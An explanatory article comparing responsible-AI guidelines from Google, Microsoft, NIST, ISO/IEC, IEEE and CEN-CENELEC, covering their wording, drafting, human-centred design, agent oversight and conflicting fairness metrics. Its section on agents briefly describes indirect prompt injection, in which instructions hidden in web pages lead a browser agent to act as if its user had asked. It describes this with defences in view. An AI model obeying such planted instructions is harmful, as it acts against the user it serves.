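# Responsible-AI development guidelines from companies and standards bodies: what they recommend, what they cover and what makes them binding

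## Who publishes the guidelines and what kind of documents they are

Responsible-AI guidelines describe how to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that they work as intended and do not harm the people they affect. Technology companies write them, mostly for engineers, and so do government agencies and standards bodies. Some are a single web page of advice, while others are dozens of pages of numbered provisions that an outside auditor can check. Most are voluntary, though a law, a contract or an employer can make one binding.

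A simple example is Google's *Responsible AI practices*, a free web page for software developers. It opens with six general recommendations:

1. Design around the people who will use the system, and try it on a small fraction of traffic before full deployment.
2. Judge it by several metrics. Google suggests user surveys, measures of overall performance, and error rates for separate groups of users.
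3. Look at the raw data, for mistakes and for gaps, such as training data from the summer only for a product that people will use all year.
4. Know the limits of the data and the model. A shoe detector that learned from stock photographs may do badly on customers' phone pictures.
5. Test each component alone and then together with the rest, as software engineers do.
6. Keep monitoring and updating the system after deployment.

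Google's advice is sensible, but so loose that a developer could hardly fail to follow it. Google tells developers to examine raw data "when possible" and to "consider" certain metrics. In its example, a fire alarm should have high recall (it should catch nearly all real fires) even if that means an occasional false alarm, but Google puts no number on "high" or "occasional". It could hardly do so on a page meant for makers of products as different as fire alarms and bird-identification apps. Google also doesn't name anyone who must sign off the work or any record that a team must keep.

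### The other documents

Microsoft wrote its Responsible AI Standard for a narrower readership, its own product teams. The company published version 2 in June 2022 and redesigned the Standard in 2026. Version 2 divides six principles (accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness) into 17 goals, each with numbered requirements. Outsiders can read and borrow from the Standard, but Microsoft has authority only over its own staff and, through contracts, over some suppliers and customers.

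The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (AI RMF) in 2023. It is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whatever its size or sector. Congress ordered the work in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but the framework is voluntary. The first part covers risk and the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. The second part, the Core, has four functions, which are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern means setting policies and responsibilities across the organisation, Map means establishing what a system is for and whom it may affect, Measure means testing and assessing the risks, and Manage means deciding what to do about them.

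NIST supplements the framework with several companion texts. Its Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. The Generative AI Profile, dated 26 July 2024 on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, applies the framework to systems that produce content such as text and images. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how well a particular product performs. A company can conform to it and still have a model that performs badly, as long as the company has the required processes for finding and handling such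 problems. An outside body can certify conformity.

Three companion standards to ISO/IEC 42001 are relevant here. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) provides guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) provides guidance on impact assessment, the documented study of whom a system may benefit or harm. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) contains requirements for bodies that audit and certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001.

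The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes the 7000 series of standards. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes a process engineers can follow to identify the values of people affected by a system and incorporate them into its technical requirements. Other standards in the series cover single topics, such as transparency (7001), data privacy (7002) and algorithmic bias (7003). Engineers can use each standard on its own.

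The newest texts come from CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing standards to accompany the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The European Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline. In October 2025, prEN 18286 became the first draft to reach public enquiry ("prEN" marks a European standard still in draft). It covers quality management for companies that must comply with the Act. At that point, CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the main set of standards ready by the end of 2026.

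### Principles, practices and requirements

Fairness is a principle, a broad aim that doesn't specify what anyone should do. Google acknowledges that "there is no standard definition of fairness", whether people or machines make the decisions, so two developers can both endorse fairness and build quite different systems.

A practice is a concrete action. For example, Google recommends measuring the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that a system wrongly flags) and the false negative rate (the share of actual positives that it misses) for each subgroup of users. A reader can tell whether a team has done this. The practice leaves open what the team should do when the rates differ, and Google warns that improving one metric may worsen another.

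A team can fail to meet a requirement, even one that leaves the details to the team. In version 2 of its Standard, Microsoft told teams working on certain systems to write down, before release, any minimum level of performance for all groups and the largest gap between groups that they would accept. Microsoft let each team choose the numbers, but a team with no document had not met the requirement. A reviewer could check this without deciding what fairness is.

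Formal standards mark these differences with auxiliary verbs. Under the drafting rules that ISO and IEC share, "shall" introduces a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. For example, a standard might state that a supplier *shall* keep a log of system failures, *should* review it every month and *may* hire a contractor for the review. A supplier with no log could not claim conformity. A supplier that reviewed its log only twice a year still could, though an auditor might ask why. Whether the supplier hired a contractor would not affect its conformity.

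IEEE applies a similar distinction to whole documents. A "standard" contains mandatory provisions, a "recommended practice" contains preferred procedures, and a "guide" offers options. Most of the 7000 series are standards, but IEEE 7010, on measuring a system's effect on human well-being, is a recommended practice.

Even requirements worded with "shall" bind only organizations that want to claim conformity with a standard. Other companies can ignore ISO/IEC 42001, for example, without breaking any rule.

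### One idea in three wordings

Monitoring after release appears in nearly all of these documents, and a comparison of the wording shows how advice hardens.

Google words its guideline like an instruction to a colleague: "Continue to monitor and update the system after deployment." It then gives practical reasons and tips. Problems will occur, so a team should allow time for them in its product plan. A quick fix such as a blocklist may not be the best long-term solution. Developers should compare a new model with the one already in service before updating. This is good advice, but teams are not bound to follow it.

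NIST wrote the Core of the AI RMF without "shall" or "should", describing practices as if they were already in place. In subcategory Manage 4.1, the organisation has put its plans for post-deployment monitoring into effect, including ways to collect and evaluate what users report, let people appeal against or override the system, respond to incidents and take the system out of service. In the first provision under Govern, policies and procedures for AI risk "are in place, transparent, and implemented effectively".

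Each of NIST's outcomes describes a desired state that a given organisation either has or has not reached. In this respect NIST went further than Google, but it set no consequence for falling short. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025) is a table that pairs provisions of the AI RMF with entries in a catalogue of security and privacy controls. A company that already audits itself against the catalogue can use the table to check NIST's outcomes in the same audits.

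The matching provision in ISO/IEC 42001 is control A.6.2.6. The organisation *shall* define and document what the ongoing operation of the AI system needs. At a minimum, this *should* include monitoring of the system and its performance, repairs, updates and support. An auditor can therefore record a failure if the documentation is missing, but only the weaker "should" applies to monitoring. An organisation may also leave out a control if it justifies the exclusion in a document called the statement of applicability. A separate annex gives more detailed guidance on operation and monitoring.

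The firmest wording of the three applies to documentation. ISO and IEC require a conforming organisation to decide how it will run its system and to record that decision, but let it choose how often to check the system and what result should cause alarm. There is a case for this flexibility, since a hospital and a music service need different schedules and thresholds. However, an outsider can learn little from a certificate about how closely anyone is monitoring a particular model.

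Microsoft and Google both write in imperatives, so a Microsoft requirement to set up and document monitoring methods looks much like a Google tip. The difference is that Microsoft's internal rules require its teams to comply.

### Who holds the pen

Google's and Microsoft's own staff write their companies' guidelines, so the texts fit the tools engineers already use and can change as soon as management agrees. Outsiders may send in criticism, but the companies don't have to publish it or reply.

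NIST says it developed the AI RMF through a "consensus-driven" process that included a formal request for information, three workshops, public comment on a concept paper and two drafts, public forums and many smaller meetings. Nobody outside NIST had a vote, however, and NIST is part of the executive branch, which can tell it what to change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. That instruction covers one of the six categories under Govern in version 1.0, which concerns workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility.

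A joint ISO/IEC subcommittee, SC 42, drafts the AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, so no single government can amend a standard on its own. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The experts who take part come mostly from companies, universities and public agencies, and their employers usually pay for their time. Large firms can afford this more easily than charities or small firms, so giving each country one vote does not guarantee that every interest has equal influence on the text.

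In IEEE, working groups draft the text and a wider group of members votes on it. At least 75 per cent of that group must return a ballot, and 75 per cent of those voting yes or no must approve. In CEN and CENELEC, each draft goes through a public enquiry before national bodies vote on it, with larger countries' votes given more weight. These processes take years. In October 2025 the two organisations agreed to let delayed AI standards skip the separate final vote if the enquiry vote went well, which saves time but removes a round of scrutiny.

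How guidelines are drafted also affects who can read them. Google, Microsoft and NIST publish theirs for free. ISO and IEC sell theirs and let people read only the opening parts, such as the scope and definitions, for free. IEEE offers much of its 7000 series free to readers who register, including IEEE 7000. ISO has adopted that standard and sells the same text as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

National standards bodies sell the European standards, at prices that vary by country. In March 2024, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission had to give two campaigning groups access to four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal cites it. The Court reasoned that such standards are part of EU law and that citizens have an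 interest in seeing the law. The same reasoning would seem to apply to AI standards once the Official Journal cites them.

| Document | Publisher and date | Written for | Typical wording | Access | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI practices | Google, web page | Software developers | Imperatives, often with "consider" | Free | Voluntary advice |
| Responsible AI Standard | Microsoft, version 2 in June 2022 | Microsoft's product teams | Imperatives that the company treats as requirements | Free | Revised in 2026 |
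| AI RMF 1.0 | NIST, January 2023 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Statements of outcomes | Free | Final version; successor in draft |
| Playbook and Generative AI Profile | NIST, 2023 and July 2024 | Users of the AI RMF | Suggested actions | Free | Companions to version 1.0 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | "Shall", with guidance in "should" | Paid | Published |
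| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 | ISO and IEC, 2023 and 2025 | Organisations managing AI risks and impacts | "Should" | Paid | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | ISO and IEC, 2025 | Certification bodies | "Shall" | Paid | Published |
| IEEE 7000 series | IEEE, from 2020 | Engineers and their managers | Mostly "shall" | Much of it free | Published number by number |
| Standards for the EU AI Act | CEN and CENELEC, first enquiry draft in October 2025 | Companies that must comply with the Act | "Shall" | Paid, through national bodies | Main set due by the end of 2026 |

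### The AI RMF and its draft successor

NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, and it is still the final version. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of its successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment. Until NIST finalizes the draft, a contract or policy that refers to the current AI RMF refers to version 1.0.

The illustration accompanying the announcement names Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so the four functions appear to remain. This is weak evidence of continuity, because the framework's working content is in the categories and subcategories under those functions, and the 2025 instruction called for deletions there.

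"SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the US government now uses for all AI. Researchers and AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a White House executive order of 29 September, directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order sets no new technical threshold. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing definition in federal law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. This definition includes spam filters. The title of the SI Risk Management Framework therefore doesn't imply that the framework is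 about machines more intelligent than people.

Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The State Department's instructions to its own staff also exempt legal language and historical records, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. Giella found both the old and new terms on the websites of federal departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". A company that deals with both the federal government and California may therefore encounter two names for the same software.

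NIST had adopted the new term before it announced the draft framework. In November, NIST (2026) invited comments on a draft report about attacks on machine-learning systems and used the phrase "Agentic SI Systems" for AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The 2025 edition was numbered NIST AI 100-2, but the new one is SP 2400-102, so a search for the old prefix will miss it.

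## Human-centred design

Google's first recommendation is to design around the people who will use a system, an idea that predates AI guidelines. ISO published a standard on human-centred design in 1999, and the current version, ISO 9241-210 (2019), applies to all interactive computer systems. Under the standard, designers find out who will use the system and in what setting, specify what those people need, produce a design, and evaluate it against those needs. If the design doesn't meet them, the designers return to whichever step went wrong.

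This cycle is harder to follow with AI. The designer of a payroll program can draw a screen and know what will appear on it, but an AI model makes errors that nobody can list beforehand, and it may behave differently after retraining. The AI guidelines therefore add advice on how much a system should do by itself, what to tell people about it and how they can overrule it.

Take a program that ranks job applications. Recruiters use it. Applicants never see it, although they have more to lose from its mistakes.

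### Who is involved and what they need

Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard required teams that built systems for making decisions about people to identify who would use the output to decide and who would be subject to the decisions. For the ranking program, these are the recruiters and the applicants. Teams recorded both groups in the impact assessment.

Under NIST's Map function, whose wording myctrl.tools' *Map* reproduces, an organisation documents its types of users, their expectations, and possible effects on individuals, communities, society and the planet. This list is longer than Microsoft's, and a team has to decide for itself how far to trace these effects. Google asks developers to engage "a diverse set of users and use-case scenarios" before and during a project.

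The next step is to study what these people need. Google gives its fullest advice on this in the *People + AI Guidebook* (2019, updated 2021), a free set of methods and examples from its People + AI Research (PAIR) team. The first exercise in PAIR's worksheet *User Needs + Defining Success* is to gather existing research and make a case for using AI at all.

Microsoft addressed the same question in its "fit for purpose" goal, which required a team to document how the system would solve the problem posed by each intended use, and how well the model's output represented what it was supposed to represent. The second requirement could be hard for the ranking program to meet if the model learned from past hiring decisions, because a high score may then mean that an applicant resembles earlier recruits rather than that they would be good at the job. If there was no evidence that the system suited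 a use, or new evidence showed that it didn't, the team had to either stop advertising that use and tell current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

IEEE 7000 examines people's values in more depth. The team first describes how the system would work in its setting and who would have a stake in it. It then considers values from several ethical standpoints, asking what good or harm the system might do, how it might affect people's character and what duties it might involve. The team groups and ranks the answers with the organisation's management, then turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. For example, job applicants might object to losing their place because they took two years off to care for a parent, so a requirement could be that a recruiter must look at any application with a career gap before rejecting it.

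Ordinary user research might never reveal that requirement, because recruiters mostly want to get through applications faster. The weak point of the IEEE process is how it ranks values, because the managers who help rank them also have a product to sell.

### One answer or several

Once a team knows what people need, it has to decide how much of the work to automate. PAIR's worksheet has teams research how users feel about automation (the system does the task) versus augmentation (the system helps a person do it). Google advises developers that a single answer is appropriate if it will probably satisfy many kinds of users and uses, and that otherwise it may be better to suggest a few options.

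Suppose a system's first suggestion is right 60 per cent of the time, its second 20 per cent and its third 10 per cent, and at most one is right each time. A product that shows only the first suggestion serves 60 per cent of its users, while one that shows all three serves 60 + 20 + 10 = 90 per cent with the same model. The designer leaves the final choice to the user, who often recognises the right answer on seeing it.

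Google explains the advantage by saying that good precision at one answer (P@1) is much more difficult to achieve than precision at a few (P@3). The advice is sound, but "precision" is the wrong term. Strictly, precision at three is the share of the three suggestions shown that are right, which here is 90 ÷ 3 = 30 per cent. Showing three suggestions instead of one therefore halves precision, from 60 to 30 per cent, even though it raises the share of users served by half, from 60 to 90 per cent. That share is usually called the hit rate or success rate at three. A team that tracked precision instead would wrongly conclude that showing three suggestions was the worse design.

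Showing three suggestions also means that everyone has to read two more, including the 60 per cent who needed only the first. In this example, 30 users in every 100 find the right answer only because of the extra suggestions. The extra suggestions are worth showing if missing the right answer is more than about 3.3 times as bad for a user as reading them. This is easily true of a search for a medicine, but it might not be true of predictive text on a phone if the suggestions were long.

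*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) is the source of Microsoft's 18 guidelines, short rules for designers that cover a user's first encounter with a system, ordinary use, errors, and changes over time. The paper proposes showing users several options until the model is good enough to act on their behalf.

### Disclosure, testing and the power to overrule

Google tells developers to build "appropriate disclosures" into features but leaves them to decide what is appropriate. Version 2 of Microsoft's Standard was more specific. Its disclosure goal covered systems that imitate human interaction, unless the use of AI was obvious, and systems that generate or alter images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. Teams had to design these systems so that people would know AI was involved, and then check whether they did.

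The 18 guidelines don't require a system to disclose that it isn't human. Amershi and colleagues considered such a rule, "establish that the bot is not human", but dropped it as too specific to one kind of AI. They kept two rules on a system's limits: make clear what it can do, and make clear how well it can do it. For a recruiter, knowing that software produced a ranking is of little use without some idea of how often the ranking is wrong.

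All the documents favour testing with users, but at different stages. Google advises developers to anticipate complaints early, then test the system with in-house staff and on a small amount of live traffic. Under ISO 9241-210, evaluation with users guides the design from the start. Microsoft required a specific test of human oversight near the end of development.

Microsoft treated human oversight as part of a system's design. A team had to name the people responsible for overseeing the system and work out which screens, alerts and training materials those people would need. Overseers had to be able to interpret the system's behaviour, know when and how to override it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The team then tested a near-release version to see whether overseers could do this in realistic conditions. If they didn't meet the team's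 criteria, the team had to agree a plan with its reviewers for managing the shortfall.

This is a good requirement because it accounts for the possibility that oversight will fail. Giving a recruiter an "override" button is easier than showing that they will notice when to press it if they have an hour to review 400 applications. NIST's Map function also includes defined and documented processes for human oversight, but each organisation decides what those processes should achieve.

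The 18 guidelines in Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* include making a system easy for everyday users to dismiss and correct, and giving them access to an explanation of what it did. Microsoft did not make the guidelines compulsory, even for its own teams. The Standard only recommended following them, and on their web page Microsoft suggests that teams use a workbook to choose which ones to prioritise.

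### What the advice rests on

Google, Apple and Microsoft have all published guidelines for designing how people interact with AI. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) finds that only Microsoft explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines.

Amershi and colleagues began with 168 possible guidelines from companies, articles and academic papers. They sorted these into 35 concepts and cut the list to 20. Eleven team members then spent an hour each looking for examples in AI products, covering 13 products in all, and reduced the list to 18.

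In the main test, 49 people with experience in designing or studying user interfaces each examined one feature of a popular product, such as a music recommender or a voice assistant, and looked for cases where it followed or broke each guideline. The study covered 20 products in ten categories, and only two came from Microsoft. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 responses: 313 cases of a guideline being followed, 277 of one being broken, 89 neutral and 106 where the participant thought the guideline did not apply. The guideline on explaining why a system did something was among the most often broken.

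Participants found the guidelines on social norms and social bias the least clear. One thought a navigation app could hardly be biased. Another, testing the same kind of app, noticed that it was designed as if its users were healthy, because it offered no way to set a walking speed. The researchers suggest that spotting such problems may require a diverse set of evaluators.

They then reworded nine guidelines and showed both versions to 11 experts. For eight of the nine, most of the experts preferred the new wording. Five experts still had some difficulty distinguishing the guideline on what a system can do from the one on how well it does it.

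This is more checking than most guidelines get, and it shows that designers can understand the rules and recognise them in real products. Nobody measured what happened to users, however, so whether products that follow the rules serve people better remains untested. The participants were also recruited through mailing lists at one large software company, although 11 were interns from universities around the world.

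In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 people from 23 product teams at 14 organisations about how they used Google's Guidebook. Nearly all were designers, user researchers or product managers, and sixteen worked at Google. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

Many practitioners used the Guidebook outside product design, to teach colleagues, give designers and engineers a shared vocabulary, and win arguments. One product manager explained that without principles, a dispute about a feature comes down to personal taste. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, using Google's as a benchmark, because they wanted examples from their own field. A designer of conversational systems pointed out that a voice product should confirm what the user said, while a chat product can offer several options.

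The interviewees' main complaint was that the Guidebook helped too late in the process. It was good for improving an existing design but less useful for deciding what to build. One team of data scientists had been trying to predict when a search would finish loading all its results, until user research showed that people cared only about the first three. Some interviewees had no chance to ask whether AI was suitable, because machine learning had already been chosen when they were given the project. Most learned of serious problems during testing or after launch.

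Interviewees often believed that the Guidebook had improved their products, but several had trouble measuring the effect. Yildirim and colleagues recruited only people who had used the Guidebook, so the sample favours it. Google's research arm funded the work, Google's lawyers took part in approving the manuscript, and two authors had helped to develop such guidelines, though they did not conduct the interviews. The complaints are perhaps the most believable findings, because these influences would tend to favour praise.

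### People who never use the product

One objection to all of this advice is that research on users leaves out people who are affected by a system but never use it. A team could interview a hundred recruiters, give them clear explanations and an easy way to correct the ranking, and still treat applicants badly. Amershi and colleagues concede that a system may follow their guidelines on norms and bias and still have serious consequences for people's lives or livelihoods.

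ISO anticipated part of the objection by choosing the term "human-centred" over "user-centred" to signal that its standard also concerns people other than users, though it notes that many treat the terms as synonyms. NIST's definition of affected people also includes those who never interact with the system. The documents differ more on whether anyone has to speak to these people than on whether to recognise them.

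| Document | Identify affected people who are not users? | Consult them? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's practices | Advised, through questions about different communities | Advised, early in the work |
| Microsoft's 18 guidelines | No, though one concerns social bias | No |
| Microsoft's Standard, version 2 | Required where the system informs decisions about people | Recommended for some groups |
| AI RMF | Yes, as a voluntary outcome | Feedback from outside the team, as a voluntary outcome |
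| ISO 9241-210 | Yes, as a recommendation | The principle of involvement concerns users |
| IEEE 7000 | Yes, as part of the process | Yes, directly or through representatives |

IEEE 7000 addresses the objection best, because its process includes asking affected people about their values. Microsoft's requirement was narrower but easier to check. Teams had to evaluate whether people subject to a decision could interpret the system's behaviour reasonably well, so a team building the ranking program would have had to consider what applicants could understand. But applicants may understand a rejection without having had any say in how the program works. To give them a say, Microsoft only recommended talking to members of groups at risk of worse service, possibly through a "community jury", a structured discussion with members of the public.

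*Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy organisation EPIC, collects the actions that NIST's companion Playbook suggests for the Map function. One is to set up regular feedback with "internal or external stakeholders" on whether the design assumptions are valid. Because of the "or", a company could follow this suggestion without consulting anyone outside the company.

There are practical reasons for the gap. The developer of a general chatbot can't list everyone its answers might affect, and a panel of twelve volunteers doesn't represent them, which limits what consultation can prove. The developer of a hiring tool that ranks applicants can hardly use this as an excuse, since it knows roughly who the applicants will be.

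Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes designing technology with communities in East Africa and South Asia, and workshops in which teenagers helped write guidance on AI companions. This work widens the range of people Microsoft consults but does not fully meet the objection, because they are mostly people who use the products or might do so.

### Agents that act for the user

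The advice changes when a system acts for the user instead of only making suggestions. An AI agent can carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a flight, filling in the form and paying. It can show the user three flights, but it should buy only one. A bad purchase costs the user money, which is more serious than a bad suggestion they can dismiss at a glance.

The first of five newer principles in the Guidebook from Google's PAIR team is now to design for the appropriate level of user autonomy. Design Principles FTW reproduces the five in *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025). Under this first principle, designers should learn when people are willing to delegate a task, how they can steer the system while it works, and when to leave control with them entirely.

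*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), which covers Google's browser, identifies indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to browsers with agents. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or a user review, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Human oversight now has to guard against attackers deceiving the agent as well as the agent's own mistakes.

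According to Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025), Chrome's agent needs the user's permission before it visits sites with banking or medical information, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message. The model has no access to the password. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) also lists posting on social media among the actions that require confirmation. SecurityWeek reports that both fixed rules and a model's assessment can trigger a request, and that the agent keeps a log of its work for the user to inspect. A separate model reviews each proposed action and can veto it.

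Microsoft's 2026 report describes tools that let customers require approval for "sensitive or irreversible actions" and let administrators block an agent or revoke its access. This test for when to ask is broader than Google's list, and the addition of irreversible actions is useful. For example, deleting a folder involves no payment, password or message, but the user may lose the folder permanently.

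In the same report, Microsoft introduces a Sensitive Interactions Policy for systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. The policy requires techniques to prevent the system from behaving as if it were human, limits meant to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled, and stronger safeguards for young people. This goes beyond the older disclosure rule, since a user can know that a companion is software and still become attached to it.

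A user who has confirmed twenty harmless requests from an agent in a morning may approve the twenty-first without reading it. Microsoft's older oversight test could expose this lapse in attention if a developer planted a few wrong actions among the right ones in a trial and counted how many of them users catch. Asking less often leaves more to the agent, but asking about everything removes much of the reason for having one. Confirmation also gives a say only to the user, and not to others the agent affects, such as a colleague who receives a mistaken message or an applicant whom a recruiter's agent turns down.

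## Evaluation with several metrics

Google's second recommendation is to judge a system by several metrics, because a single metric can't show developers how they are trading one kind of error against another. The simplest case is a classifier, which sorts things into categories. With only two categories, such as fire and no fire, each prediction has one of four outcomes.

| | The alarm goes off | The alarm stays silent |
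|---|---|---|
| There is a fire | True positive | False negative |
| There is no fire | False positive | True negative |

Most of the metrics in the guidelines are ratios of these four counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of alarms that are real.
- Recall is the share of real fires that set off the alarm.
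- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real fires that the alarm misses, so it equals 1 minus recall.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of cases without a fire in which the alarm goes off anyway.

Suppose an engineer tests a smoke alarm on 10,000 recordings from people's kitchens, ten of which contain a fire. The alarm detects nine of the fires and also goes off in 90 of the other recordings. Its recall is 90 per cent and its false positive rate is 90 ÷ 9,990, or 0.9 per cent. Its precision is only 9 ÷ 99, or 9 per cent, because fires are so rare that even a low false positive rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. Its accuracy is 99.1 per cent, but an alarm that never went off would score 99.9 per cent, because it would be wrong only about the ten fires.

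The right metric depends on which error does more harm, which is why Google favours high recall for a fire alarm. The working alarm catches nine fires but also raises 90 false alarms, so it is better than the dead one if missing a fire is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, which few people would dispute. False alarms still matter, because a household that gets too many may take the battery out. For a program that closes bank accounts on suspicion of fraud, precision matters more, since each false positive locks an innocent customer out of their money.

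Google also suggests combining short-term measures, such as how often people click on a suggestion, with long-term ones, such as how much a customer is worth over the years. A news app could get more clicks from misleading headlines and still lose subscribers. Both measure business results, though, and a product can do well on both while serving some users badly.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

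Google gives people who stutter as an example of a badly served group. A speech recogniser may work for American adults in general but handle stuttered speech poorly, and this would hardly change the average error rate over all users. Separate error rates for each group expose such gaps, but it may be impossible to close all of them at once.

A hypothetical lender uses a model to predict which applicants will fail to repay, and refuses everyone the model flags. The lender tests the model on 1,000 past applicants from each of two groups. The base rate, meaning the share who failed to repay, is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. The model has the same precision in both groups (80 per cent of the applicants it flags failed to repay) and misses the same share of defaulters (20 per cent).

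| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulted, and the model flagged them | 400 | 160 |
| Repaid | 500 | 800 |
| Repaid, but the model flagged them | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be turned away as one in group B. The lender can correctly reply that flagged borrowers in both groups have the same 80 per cent chance of default.

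The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Call the base rate p. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, which at 80 per cent precision is one wrong flag for every four right ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who repay, 1 − p, gives

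FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. When two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The only exceptions are models that produce no false positives or no true positives.

Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the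 groups, a program that wrongly flagged anyone could pass both tests only by missing a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other.

The lender could equalise its false positive rates, but something else would have to change:

- It could bring group A down to 5 per cent and keep precision at 80 per cent. The model would then catch only 100 of the 500 defaulters in group A, instead of 400.
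- It could bring group B up to 20 per cent by wrongly refusing 160 reliable borrowers instead of 40. A flag in group B would then be right only half the time.
- It could find better data on group A and cut the wrong flags there from 100 to 25. This is clearly the best of the three, if such data exist, but precision would rise to 94 per cent in group A and stay at 80 per cent in group B.

Some people would rather test whether each group gets loans at the same rate. The lender refuses 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. If it refused 35 per cent of each, it would refuse 350 people in group B, where only 200 would default, so it would turn away at least 150 reliable borrowers. Even a model that made no mistakes would fail this test, though it would pass all the others.

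### Which metric should give way

None of the guidelines specifies which metric to use for every system. Microsoft went furthest, in version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard. For systems that allocate resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare, it specified comparing the rates at which each group receives them. Each team then set the largest difference it would accept. For the lender, the difference between groups is 30 percentage points.

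Once a metric was chosen, Microsoft still gave teams plenty of room to miss their target. They had to rework the design to reduce the difference, but Microsoft acknowledged that "it is seldom clear how to make such trade-offs" and told them to consult their attorney. They could also document "justifiable factors" that accounted for any remaining difference. The lender could name the groups' different default rates as such a factor, and in the example these account for the entire 30 points. Teams did have to publish remaining differences for customers, but the customer here is the lender, so the applicants might never see the figures.

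Microsoft had a separate goal for systems, such as speech recognition, that may work less well for some groups. Teams chose their own metrics and set the minimum performance and the maximum gap between groups. They had to consider groups defined by one factor and by several together, so a team might check older women as well as women and older people. Under the reliability goal, which applied to every AI system, teams also documented an acceptable overall error rate and the conditions in which the system should achieve it. Some uses might need lower false positive or false negative rates. A team that couldn't meet its criteria had to reconsider what the system was for, which makes sense if, for example, a face recogniser works only in good light.

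In the Measure function of its AI RMF, NIST recommends that organisations choose metrics for their most significant risks first and document any risks they can't measure. It also recommends evaluating fairness and bias, and involving outside assessors or experts who didn't build the system. NIST expects performance tests to include measures of uncertainty. When desirable characteristics conflict, measurement is supposed to give managers a traceable basis for a decision, but NIST doesn't tell them what to decide and explicitly declines to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

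ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, covers how to measure classifier performance properly. It defines the standard metrics, sets conditions for a fair comparison between models, and describes statistical tests of whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. This helps a buyer who wants to know which of two models is more accurate, but it doesn't help much with the dispute between the lender and its applicants, because both sides agree on the numbers. ISO and IEC describe metrics for comparing groups in a separate report, TR 24027.

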